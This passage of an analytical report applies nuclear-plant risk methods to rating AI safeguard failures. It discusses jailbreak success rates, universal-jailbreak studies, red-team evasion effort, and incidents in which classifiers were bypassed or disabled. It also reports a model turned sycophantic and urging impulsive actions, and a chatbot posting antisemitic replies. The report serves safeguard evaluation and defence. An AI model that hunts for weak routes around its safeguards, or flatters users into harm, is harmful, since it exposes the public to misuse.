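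The measure depends heavily on the type of attack, however. Single-message attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.74 percent of the time, compared with 24.68 percent for attacks spread over several messages. For Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate was more than 54 percentage points higher with the multi-message attacks, while all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted those attacks better than single-message ones. Testing only single messages could therefore miss a serious weakness in how a safeguard handles conversations.

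A success rate per request also differs from P_deg, the chance that a whole project succeeds. The project in the earlier invented example needed 140 answers, and a person who gets a refusal can try again. Evasion-cost curves come closer to measuring P_deg. In the method Clymer and colleagues describe, each red-teamer (a person paid to break the safeguards) works through a set of harmful requests, and evaluators plot the number fulfilled against the hours spent. They grade each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

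Account bans need separate treatment, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, evaluators don't ban anyone but tell red-teamers when a ban would have occurred and add a time penalty. They base the penalty on how long another team takes to evade the identity checks. To rate a finding, evaluators would produce the curves for both the intact and the degraded safeguard and run both sets through the uplift model.

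*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), from the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons, defines a third measure, the Resilience Gap. This is a model's share of acceptable answers to ordinary hazardous prompts minus its share when the same prompts are wrapped in jailbreaks. The 39 text models tested averaged 79.89 percent on ordinary prompts and 60.07 percent under attack, a gap of about 20 points. Every model did worse under attack.

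The gap between the ordinary and under-attack scores does not measure lost protection, despite its name, because the safeguard is in the same state in both measurements and only the prompts change. The gap can stay the same even when protection is lost. If a fault lowered a model's ordinary score from 80 to 70 and its under-attack score from 60 to 50, the gap would still be 20. For a finding, the useful comparison is between the under-attack scores with and without the fault. Goel and colleagues say that their grades do not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

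Their results also show how much scores depend on the judge, the language model that grades answers as acceptable or not. On a test set of jailbreak prompts, the judge passed 17.1 percent of the bad answers and failed 29.7 percent of the good ones. If it had the same error rates on ordinary prompts, even a perfectly safe model could score no more than 70.3 percent, yet the average was 79.89. So the judge's error rates must vary with the kind of prompt, and some of the 20 points may come from the judge. The judge could also skew a comparison of intact and degraded safeguards if the degraded one lets through a different style of answer.

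### Test results from 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its results as the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His AISI team needed about 10 minutes for the first and more than 7 hours for the second. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the increase at 40 times for biological misuse. AISI has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

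The time experts need to break a safeguard also varies within one model. Davies gives about 5 hours for biological misuse and roughly 10 minutes for other harmful categories on the same model. He attributes the difference to the effort companies have put into a narrow set of requests. Evaluators therefore have to specify which harm a finding concerns. A fault in the biology classifier could remove hours of protection, while the same fault in a category that experts can already break in 10 minutes would remove little.

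*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a more recent study by the nonprofit FAR.AI, compares how well the flagship models of four companies resist jailbreaks. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play personas, false claims of authority and text encodings, mostly from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers screened every jailbreak on a few requests, then tested the ones that passed on up to 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in a domain.

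| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |

These differences are between companies, but assessing a finding requires the difference between two states of one model's safeguard. The study's closest comparison is between Grok 4.5 and its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The expert's set included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, it included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. An update can strengthen one protection and weaken another, and a single score for the whole model would hide this.

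The zeros for Claude Fable 5 are compatible with the results of *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), in which an automated campaign got hundreds of harmful answers from the same model, counting only those that at least four of five judge models confirmed. Timm and colleagues looked for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most requests, while the campaign counted any request that got through. They also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which produced most of the harmful answers in the campaign. The campaign's measure is more relevant to a harm that needs only a few answers, but a universal jailbreak matters more for a long project.

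GPT-5.6 Sol also had a universal jailbreak that the FAR.AI toolkit did not find. It got the model to help with cyberattacks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

### What a test with no failures can show

If a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean result satisfies

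(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When Timm and colleagues had people check 100 randomly chosen responses by Claude Opus 4.7 to jailbreak attempts, the checkers found no success. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate was below about 3 percent. To get the bound down to 1 in 1,000 they would have needed about 3,000 responses.

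This is a serious problem for findings about strong safeguards. Suppose a classifier normally misses 1 attack in 10,000, and a fault makes it miss 1 in 1,000. A tester who runs 300 attacks without the fault and 300 with it has a 72 percent chance of seeing no misses in either set, and so no sign that the miss rate has risen tenfold.

The lower bound on cost for the two strongest models comes from the same rule. None of 1,000 random combinations from the toolkit was a universal jailbreak, so at most about 3 in 1,000 of all its combinations are, and an attacker picking at random would need at least 333 tries on average. Timm and colleagues estimate that this search would cost $14,200 and say they are 95 percent confident an attacker would have to spend at least that much. Strictly, $14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost, because even at a rate of 3 in 1,000, about one attacker in twenty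 would succeed within the first 17 tries.

The floor also applies only to people who search at random. On Grok 4.5, 6.3 percent of the random jailbreaks were universal, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. The rule of three is valid only if the trials are sampled the same way as real attacks, and nobody has a representative sample of future attacks. The trials are also not fully independent, because every jailbreak in the study is assembled from the same 67 building blocks.

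A search can also report zero universal jailbreaks because the judge missed successful ones. The FAR.AI judge missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks that people had identified, and 33 percent of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 percent, below the 75 percent bar. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The misses can't be spread quite evenly, because elsewhere the same judge counted ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but the random search's zero is still weaker evidence than it looks. A rater comparing two states of a safeguard should have people check a sample of answers from each.

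### Attackers respond to the weakness

The chance of getting past an AI safeguard depends on what attackers know, since they search for weaknesses, share methods that work and abandon those that don't. By contrast, the NRC can treat a pump's failure rate as a property of the pump because publishing the rate doesn't change it.

An average over attempts can therefore be far too low. The 6.3 percent for Grok 4.5 applies to someone still searching for a universal jailbreak. Once they find one, they will use it for everything, and it will work on at least three quarters of the requests in its domain.

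Averaging over people causes the same problem. In the earlier example, getting past the intact safeguard took 62 days, and an attempt had a 0.1 percent chance of success. With the degraded safeguard, it took 2 days and the chance was 0.4 percent. Suppose ten testers try the degraded safeguard and only one finds the weakness. The other nine still need 62 days, so the team's average chance of success is 0.13 percent, barely above the figure for the intact safeguard. If that tester's method then appears on a forum, everybody needs 2 days and the chance is 0.4 percent. The increase is therefore 0.3 percentage points, ten times the 0.03 points implied by the team's average.

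Jailbreaking methods spread from one user to another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X rather than sign the confidentiality agreements that developers' bounty programmes require. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

Red-team results can also be too pessimistic. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, including in some cases the model's weights. Testers are often experts, and they don't risk arrest. Graders may also give credit for useless answers. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct. They note earlier evidence that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, although newer research suggests this effect disappears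 as models become more capable.

Attackers also take the easiest route available. Suppose they can reach a model through a chat app, where getting past the safeguards takes 7 days, or through a programming interface, where it takes 5. If a fault cuts the time on the app to 6 days, nothing changes, because the programming interface is still easier. If the fault cuts it to 1 day, attackers save 4 days, because they could already get through the programming interface in 5. Testing only the app would overstate the lost protection in both cases.

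Finally, the Frontier Model Forum points out that even an intact safeguard can become less effective as attackers develop new methods. An analyst who compared a March test of the intact classifier with a June test of the degraded one would wrongly attribute three months of attackers' progress to the fault. Both tests should use the attacks that were in circulation while the safeguard was degraded.

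### Layers fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, each tested alone, gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. Suppose that refusal training lets through 1 disguised request in 10, a classifier that screens requests lets through 1 in 50, and a classifier that screens answers also lets through 1 in 50. If these failures are independent, a disguised request has a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting past all three. When the request classifier goes down, that chance rises to 1 in 500, an increase of about 1 in 500.

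But the same three individual test results are consistent with very different losses. If the two classifiers miss exactly the same requests, the request classifier added no protection, so losing it doesn't increase the risk. At the other extreme, every request that gets past the answer classifier might also get past the refusal training, with only the request classifier stopping it. The loss is then 1 in 50, ten times the product.

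The assistant and the classifiers are likely to miss some of the same attacks. The daily retraining that Clymer and colleagues describe uses the same reported jailbreaks for both, so neither is trained on a kind of attack that nobody has reported. But layers can also complement each other. For example, a heavily encoded request may get past a text filter but be unreadable to the assistant.

The NRC handbook shows how to handle common-cause failure among identical machines, using the example of a plant with three diesel generators, each of which has a 2.7 percent chance of failing while running. Once one has failed, the chance of losing the other two would be about 7 × 10⁻⁴ if their failures were independent. The possibility of a shared cause adds 3.9 × 10⁻³, more than five times as much. Before the first failure, shared causes contributed only about 1 × 10⁻⁴ to the chance of losing all three.

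Analysts are not allowed to lower the new figure on the grounds that the other two generators later passed a test. The generators would probably pass anyway, and passing doesn't rule out the small chance that they could fail from the same cause. Similarly, if a developer finds a hole in one classifier, showing that the other still blocks the usual test prompts doesn't establish that the two fail independently.

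The NRC can calculate such figures because its database holds records of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021. AI developers have no shared equivalent. The NRC's models also generally include shared causes only among redundant parts of one system, and the handbook treats shared causes across different systems as beyond current practice. An AI analyst would most need to model causes shared across systems, because refusal training and a classifier are different systems with the same developer and often the same data.

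Evaluators can avoid this problem by attacking all the layers together, once with the faulty layer as it was during the finding and once with it repaired. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing safeguards both individually and in combination. Testing a safeguard alone locates a fault more precisely, but a finding's rating should be based on the combined test, which can expose weaknesses among parts that each work correctly alone.

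### Effort is easier to measure than probability

Someone who accepts all these objections could reply that a rating doesn't need a fixed failure probability. Evaluators can measure effort instead, by having two comparable teams attack the intact and the degraded safeguard with the same requests and counting the hours or dollars each team spends. This count includes the effort of searching for attacks that work. The uplift model also takes effort as its input, so an analyst who has evasion-effort curves for both versions of the safeguard needs no separate failure probability.

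This is a good reply and the best available basis for an estimate, but the numbers are still imprecise. Davies calls time a pretty rough metric. His team needed only 10 minutes for the weaker model because it used a public attack it already knew. If the team had needed to invent an attack, the improvement between the two models would have looked smaller. Prior knowledge also affects the results if one team tests both states, because whatever it learns in the first test speeds up the second. Separate teams avoid that problem but may differ in skill.

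The dollar cost of a jailbreak also depends on the attacker's method. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker who tries each jailbreak on eight requests before testing it fully would spend $102 to break Grok 4.5 for chemistry and $307 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips this screening would spend $719 on Grok and $3,300 on Gemini. Gemini is thus 3 times as expensive to break as Grok with screening and 4.6 times as expensive without it. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried. A tester can therefore have some confidence about which of two states is weaker, but less about the size of the difference.

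Converting effort into risk also requires the ratio of a novice's time to an expert's. Suppose a fault cut the time experts need from AISI's 7 hours back to 10 minutes. If novices were as fast as the institute's experts, the fault would save them about one working day on a project that takes 28 days even without safeguards, and P_deg would hardly differ from P_int. If novices needed a hundred times as long, the intact safeguard would add 88 working days to the project and the degraded one would add 2, so the fault would matter a great deal. A developer could narrow that range by paying some novices to attempt the same requests as the experts, with the safeguard both intact and degraded.

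## How long the safeguard was degraded

The incremental-risk formula multiplies the protection lost by the exposure time, so an exposure time that is ten times too long makes the risk estimate ten times too high. The dates of the exposure can be hard to establish. A generator that won't start today may have broken yesterday or a month ago, and the NRC has rules for choosing between such dates.

### The NRC's clock

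The NRC handbook defines exposure time as the period for which a degraded condition is "reasonably known to have existed". The analyst looks for the last time the equipment worked, either in a test or when the plant needed it, and measures the time *t* from then until it failed or somebody discovered the fault. What happens next depends on the cause:

- If the failure dates from that last successful operation, the exposure time is *t* plus the repair time. A technician might have left a valve in the wrong position when shutting the equipment down after the test. The analyst also uses the whole of *t* if nobody has established the cause.
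- If the failure could have begun at any time since, as with corrosion, the exposure time is *t*/2 plus the repair time. Half is the average when every moment is equally likely.

Suppose the toy plant's generator passes a test on 1 June and fails to start on 21 June, and the operator repairs and retests it by 23 June. If a misplaced valve caused the failure, the exposure time is 20 + 2 = 22 days and ΔCDF is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is Yellow. If corrosion caused it, the exposure time is 10 + 2 = 12 days and ΔCDF is 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is White. An operator that can't explain the failure gets Yellow, so it has a good reason to investigate.

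The NRC lets analysts halve the exposure time only for hard failures, where the equipment would not have worked at all. If the analyst has raised the failure probability to reflect a hidden weakness, that probability already includes the uncertainty, and halving the time would count it twice. Someone analyzing an AI safeguard could easily make this mistake by halving the exposure time when P_deg is already an average over attackers who may or may not have found the weakness.

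The handbook usually limits exposure time to one year, even for a design flaw that has existed since construction. The analyst reports the longer duration separately, as a qualitative factor.

When one deficiency causes several failures, the analyst adds up their exposure periods. If two failures overlap, the risk differs between the time with only the first, the time with both and the time with only the second. The analyst can't combine unrelated failures by blaming them all on poor management. If a botched repair causes the next failure, the second exposure period includes the time spent on that repair.

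### Faults with a timestamp

Configuration errors are the AI faults whose start is easiest to determine, because they usually begin with a logged change. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Its developer, xAI, blamed a code update that had brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. The update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, according to the company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Staff noticed the replies the next morning, and xAI disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

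The exposure time is 16 hours, even if the repair took longer, because a disabled bot can't post. The NRC likewise excludes repair time during a reactor shutdown if the fault matters only when the reactor is running.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o began and ended at different times for different users. The update made the model sycophantic, to the point of validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back before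 paying users. A paying user who was among the first to receive the update could have had it for about five days, and a free user who was among the last for between three and four.

Sunday night's change was a partial repair, so the model was in two different degraded states. An analyst can treat each state as a segment and add them up:

incremental risk = D × Σ tᵢ × (aᵢ × Pᵢ − a × P_int).

Here segment i lasts tᵢ years, with an attempt rate of aᵢ and a chance of success of Pᵢ. The attempt rate with an intact safeguard is a, and D is the damage per success. With one segment and a constant attempt rate, this is the original formula.

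Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a much longer exposure. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that a flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

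Eleven months is just inside the NRC's limit, but the period should be divided into a segment for each model. Anthropic had much more capable models at the end of the period than at the start, so a month without classifiers probably mattered more in 2026 than in 2025.

Contractors on the same platforms also exploited a separate flaw to use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could access without the blocking classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Almost all of the exposure came before anyone at the company knew, so an instant fix would have barely reduced the total.

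### What counts as the last successful test

A test can date the start of a fault only if the safeguard would have failed the test with that fault present. The NRC accepts a successful response to a real demand as a successful test, and a popular AI model gets harmful requests all day. But blocking a plainly worded request shows only that the classifier is switched on, because it might still miss the same request when the wording hides its purpose.

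OpenAI's checks on an update to GPT-4o illustrate the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so none of the favourable results would count as a successful test of the property that failed.

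A test also has to follow the same route as the traffic. Anthropic's classifiers could have passed every test on its public service while contractors' conversations bypassed them. The company's previous risk report, in February 2026, did not include the contractor platforms as a source of risk. That traffic had no last successful test, so the degraded period has to be counted from when the safeguard should first have been running.

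Developers could make on-off faults easy to date by sending a known harmful request through every route once an hour. If one got through, the fault would be at most an hour old. Weaknesses to new jailbreaks are harder to date, because a red team can miss a weakness that already exists. But a developer that archives its models and classifiers can try a new jailbreak on every earlier version and see when it began to work. Nuclear operators can't do the same with a pump, because they can't restore it to an earlier state.

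Some faults, such as a lapse in a classifier's daily retraining, degrade a safeguard gradually. Under the NRC's rule for pumps that wear out only while running, the exposure begins when the pump could no longer have run for the 24 hours required in the risk model, which may be long before it breaks. In the handbook's example, a pump that runs for four hours a month fails at the end of September, so the exposure time is six months. By the same logic, the classifier's exposure begins when it would first have missed an attack that the retrained version would have caught. That could be before anyone saw it miss one, or well after the retraining stopped.

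### Release, discovery or publicity

A jailbreak may have been possible since the day the model came out, even if nobody knew. Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 January, somebody discovers a jailbreak on 1 June and posts it on a forum on 20 June, and the developer fixes it on 30 June. The table uses the earlier invented example, with 50 attempts a year and a chance of success that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 percent.

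| Clock starts at | Exposure time | Expected extra successes |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 180 days | 0.074 |
| Discovery | 29 days | 0.012 |
| Publicity | 10 days | 0.004 |

The choice of start date changes the result by a factor of 18, and the difference can be larger in real cases. Researchers at the security firm Radware found a way to extract Gmail data through ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI had launched in February 2025. News of the flaw came in September, after OpenAI had fixed it, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). Counting from the tool's release gives an exposure of up to about seven months, while counting from the first news of the flaw gives none because it had already been fixed.

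For a jailbreak, the degraded period should usually start when somebody finds it. AISI has broken every system it has tested, so counting from release would mean that every model had been degraded from the start. The NRC's baseline includes the ordinary chance that a pump fails, and P_int should likewise include the ordinary chance that somebody finds a new jailbreak, so the extra risk begins only when somebody finds one. For a configuration error, the period should start when the error was made, even if that was on release day, because the design never allowed for it.

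The publicity clock, by contrast, can start too late because it leaves out anyone who found the method earlier and kept quiet, and those people may be the most dangerous. The discovery clock is the best of the three, but an attacker may have found the method months before anyone reported it, so the developer has to search for the first use in whatever logs it has kept. Anthropic did something similar for the contractor platforms when it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the gap. Staff then read the 62 flagged conversations that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

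Even the date of discovery can be ambiguous. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI at first thought the flaws couldn't be exploited. Its team later combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. The flaws alone had apparently given attackers nothing, so the degraded period should be counted from the discovery of the combined attack.

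With the segment formula, there is no need to choose a single measure of how long the safeguard was degraded. In the invented example, nobody knows the jailbreak before 1 June, so that segment adds no risk. From 1 to 20 June a few people know it, and the average chance of success might rise to 0.13 percent, which adds 0.0008 expected successes. If publicity then doubles the attempt rate to 100 a year and everyone uses the method, the last ten days add 0.0096 expected successes, which is more than nine tenths of the extra risk in a third of the time since discovery.

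### When a patch counts as a repair

Under the NRC's rules, equipment returns to service only after staff remove its out-of-service tags and it passes a test of its safety function. A developer's announcement that it has fixed a jailbreak meets neither condition.

The patch first has to reach everyone, which took about a day with GPT-4o, and then someone has to test it against the original attack and close variants. If a classifier blocks one wording but not a paraphrase, the safeguard has not been repaired, and the time should still count as degraded. If attackers take a week to find the paraphrase, there are two exposures with the same cause, and the NRC's rule would add them together.

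OpenAI's work with AISI on biological misuse comes closer to the nuclear standard. From May to August 2025, AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes of the safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. OpenAI also tested its improved monitoring against the universal jailbreaks AISI had found. Towards the end, AISI's testers could still find universal attacks, but developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. Whether the safeguards then counted as repaired depends on what OpenAI originally designed them to do.

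Retraining can also weaken protection that used to work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that when the company retrained its biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests, it checked that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful ones. If such a repair created a new weakness, the NRC's rule for botched repairs would add the time spent on the first repair to the second exposure.

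Published repair times are short. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI reported within one business day. SecurityWeek reported that a flaw called AgentForger, which the security firm Zenity disclosed on 4 June, was fixed four days later, on 8 June. These figures start from the report, however, and exclude the time before it. They are also probably shorter than is typical, since a company is more likely to publish a repair time it is proud of.

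### A sudden failure, simulated

Under all of these rules, two weeks of exposure counts as twice as bad as one. This is nearly true for a reactor, because the grid is equally likely to fail on any day while safety equipment is out of service. Misuse takes preparation, though, so the harm from a weak safeguard may occur long after the weakness begins.

Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a safeguard fails completely overnight. Novices start projects on random dates and make slow progress against the intact safeguard. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears, and the assistant then behaves as though it had no safeguards. People partway through a project keep the chance of success they have built up, but it now grows as fast as it would for someone at the same point with an unprotected assistant. Averaging many runs gives the risk per unit of time.

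The risk has levelled off before the jailbreak, then climbs quickly and levels off again at a higher value. With the settings Clymer and colleagues chose for their example, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, if necessary by restricting access to the assistant, so its response is fast enough.

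The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, and the month begins when the developer's evaluations show risk rising towards the threshold, so the developer has up to two months to notice. Clymer and colleagues have the developer test continuously during deployment, with a red team that watches social media and can buy jailbreaks on black markets. A developer that took eleven months to notice, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms, would be far too late.

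Both durations are illustrative. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response arbitrary, and the three-month lag would be shorter if the risk started closer to the threshold or if the jailbreak attracted more attempts, which the simulation does not allow for.

A safety case asks whether risk passes the threshold, so a repair after two months would be a success. A finding has to count the extra risk from the first day. Write h_deg(t) for the expected harm per unit of time at time t, given the failure, and h_int(t) for what it would have been with the safeguard intact. Then

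incremental risk = ∫ [h_deg(t) − h_int(t)] dt,

and the integral runs until the two curves meet again, which may be well after the repair.

### Adding the repair

The simulation leaves out the repair, but the invented example can illustrate its effect. In that example, a project takes 90 days with the safeguard intact and 30 days with it degraded. Assume that work proceeds at a steady pace and that the share of people still trying falls linearly from 40 percent at day 30 to 10 percent at day 90.

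If unfinished work is worthless after the repair and nobody had a head start, only projects that start and finish during the exposure benefit, so any exposure of up to 30 days is harmless. An analyst would then replace the exposure time T with T − 30 days, or with zero if T is less than 30 days.

The other possibility is that unfinished work keeps its value. Everyone in the middle of a project then gets three days' work done in one while the safeguard is weak, which saves them two days, and continues at the old pace after the repair. On the first day of exposure, this helps people who started on any of the previous 90 days, for a total saving of 90 × 2 = 180 days per daily starter. As people finish sooner, fewer are at work at any one time, and after a month the saving has fallen to 30 × 2 = 60. Added up over an exposure of T days, the total is

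- 180T − 2T², if T is 30 or less;
- 60T + 1,800, if T is more than 30.

The original formula corresponds to 60T. Expected successes equal 60T multiplied by 50/365 (the number of people who start each day), 0.005 (the extra share of people who finish for each day saved), and 0.01 (the chance that a finished project succeeds).

| Exposure time | Original formula | Unfinished work is worthless | Unfinished work keeps its value |
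|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.0012 | 0 | 0.0036 |
| 30 days | 0.012 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 300 days | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The original formula is accurate enough for a 300-day exposure. For a three-day exposure, the incremental risk could be zero or three times the formula's estimate, depending on whether attackers can use what they already have. Most incidents that developers fix quickly fall in this uncertain range.

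### Attacks that finish first

The three-month lag exists because the simulated projects take a long time. Clymer and colleagues say a one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and leave such threats as an open question. Cyberattacks are an obvious candidate. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), on misuse of its Claude models, finds that AI lets attackers operate faster and with fewer resources. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent gave control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a single session. Even a fix within one business day would come too late for a user whose session had been hijacked.

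Fast attacks also change the effect of exposure time. Some people may have everything ready except for an answer that the safeguard refuses to give. If they keep trying, they will all get through soon after it fails. Call the number of such people B. The formula becomes

incremental risk = (B + attempt rate × exposure time) × (P_deg − P_int) × damage per success.

Suppose B is 10 and new attempts arrive at 50 a year. A one-day exposure gives about 10.1 attempts and a 30-day exposure gives 14.1. The longer exposure carries only 1.4 times the risk of the shorter one, because most of the attempts come on the first day. A developer that took a month to fix this weakness would deserve a worse rating than the figures suggest, but one that fixed it in a day would not deserve a low rating.

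B is hard to estimate. Repeated refusals to the same account give some indication, but many of those accounts will belong to researchers or curious people with no plan. B also depends on whether the people waiting learn of the failure before the repair.

### Harm that outlasts the repair

The risk from a degraded classifier can continue after the repair, because someone who saved the answers it let through can use them years later or pass them on. A repaired generator, by contrast, protects the plant as well as it did before.

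Stolen model weights are the extreme case, because the thief can run the model without safeguards for as long as it remains useful. Distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers, is a less direct route. The second model may acquire the dangerous abilities without the safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worried mainly about this when contractors got access to Mythos Preview. Nobody took the model's weights in that incident, and Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that anyone had used the access for biological weapons.

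For harm of this kind, the length of the exposure matters only through the chance that something escapes. Write q for the extra chance that the weights or a distilled copy got out because of the weakness, H for the number of years the copy stays useful, and P_free for the chance of success with an unprotected model. If anyone can then obtain the copy, the added risk is

q × attempt rate × H × (P_free − P_int) × damage per success.

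Suppose a two-day fault leaves the model with no safeguards and also creates a 1 percent chance that its weights escape. In the invented example, P_free is 0.44 percent and P_int is 0.1 percent, a difference of 0.0034. If the copy stays useful for three years, the possible escape adds 0.01 × 50 × 3 × 0.0034 = 0.0051 expected successes. Applying the original formula to the two days alone gives 0.0009, which would miss most of the risk.

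A longer exposure raises q, but q can never exceed 1. Once a copy of the weights is public, stealing them again or leaving the safeguard degraded for another month adds almost nothing. H has a much larger effect by then. The NRC's usual one-year limit should not apply to H, because that limit caps the duration of the fault and H measures the duration of its consequences.

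## How many chances the weakness had to cause harm

The toy plant loses outside power about once in 34 years, so its backup generator is rarely needed except in tests. If all 95 operating US reactors were like it, they would need their generators fewer than three times a year in total. By contrast, people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 30,000 a second, and a classifier that screens requests has to work on every one.

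A safeguard's deployment scale is the number of users, requests and running copies of a model that depend on it. The incremental-risk formula uses the attempt rate instead. The two can differ enormously because very few chatbot users are trying to cause a catastrophe.

### From users to serious attempts

| What is counted | Example | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Users | everyone who opened the app this week | in neither formula, though it helps to estimate the other counts |
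| Requests | every message they sent | in the formula for common harms, if the failure rate is per request |
| Malicious or sensitive requests | requests for malware, messages about suicide | in the formula for common harms, if the failure rate is per request of that kind |
| Serious attempts | projects of more than two weeks aimed at large-scale harm | in the formula for rare catastrophic harms |

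With a common harm, a single bad answer can do damage. The analyst therefore counts answers:

extra failed responses = requests per year × exposure time × (F_deg − F_int),

where F_deg and F_int are the shares of those requests that get a bad answer with the degraded and the intact safeguard.

A single AI answer usually does little to help someone cause a rare catastrophic harm, so the analyst counts whole attempts. The invented example had 50 attempts a year, each needing 140 answers, for a total of 7,000 requests a year. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, that is about one in every 130 million messages. An analyst who multiplied those requests by the chance that an attempt succeeds would overstate the risk by a factor of 140. Using all malicious requests would overstate it even more, since most are not part of a serious attempt.

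### A common harm, worked through

Some of the numbers are available for conversations about suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time, so this comes to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, which would be 9 million of the 18 billion messages.

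OpenAI had just updated GPT-5. In its automated test, 77 percent of the earlier version's answers met the company's standard, compared with 91 percent of the new version's. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. So 1.26 million, which is 14 percent of those 9 million messages, is not a reliable estimate of how many more bad answers users would get if a fault brought the earlier version back for a week.

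For real traffic, OpenAI gave only a relative figure, an estimated 65 percent fall in failures. Absolute rates came later from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. A grading model judged that 3.7 of every 100,000 answers by GPT-5.4 gave unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide. Suppose a fault undid an improvement of 65 percent. The rate would rise to 3.7/0.35, or 10.6 per 100,000. With one answer per message, the extra failures in a week would be

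18 × 10⁹ × (10.6 − 3.7)/100,000 ≈ 1.2 million.

This is close to the figure from the hard test, but probably by luck. The two calculations use different models, different definitions of failure and different parts of ChatGPT's traffic.

The second figure is also uncertain. The rate of 3.7 per 100,000 is based on roughly 26 flagged answers in a sample of about 700,000, so from sampling error alone, the number of extra failures could be anywhere from 0.8 million to 1.8 million. The sample covers only the GPT-5 models that reason before answering. It leaves out business customers and Temporary Chats, which someone might prefer for a conversation about suicide. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 30,000, false alarms would account for nearly the whole rate. They would not cancel out when the intact and degraded rates are compared, because the degraded rate is calculated from the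 intact one. A steady rate of false alarms would cancel only if the same grader had measured both.

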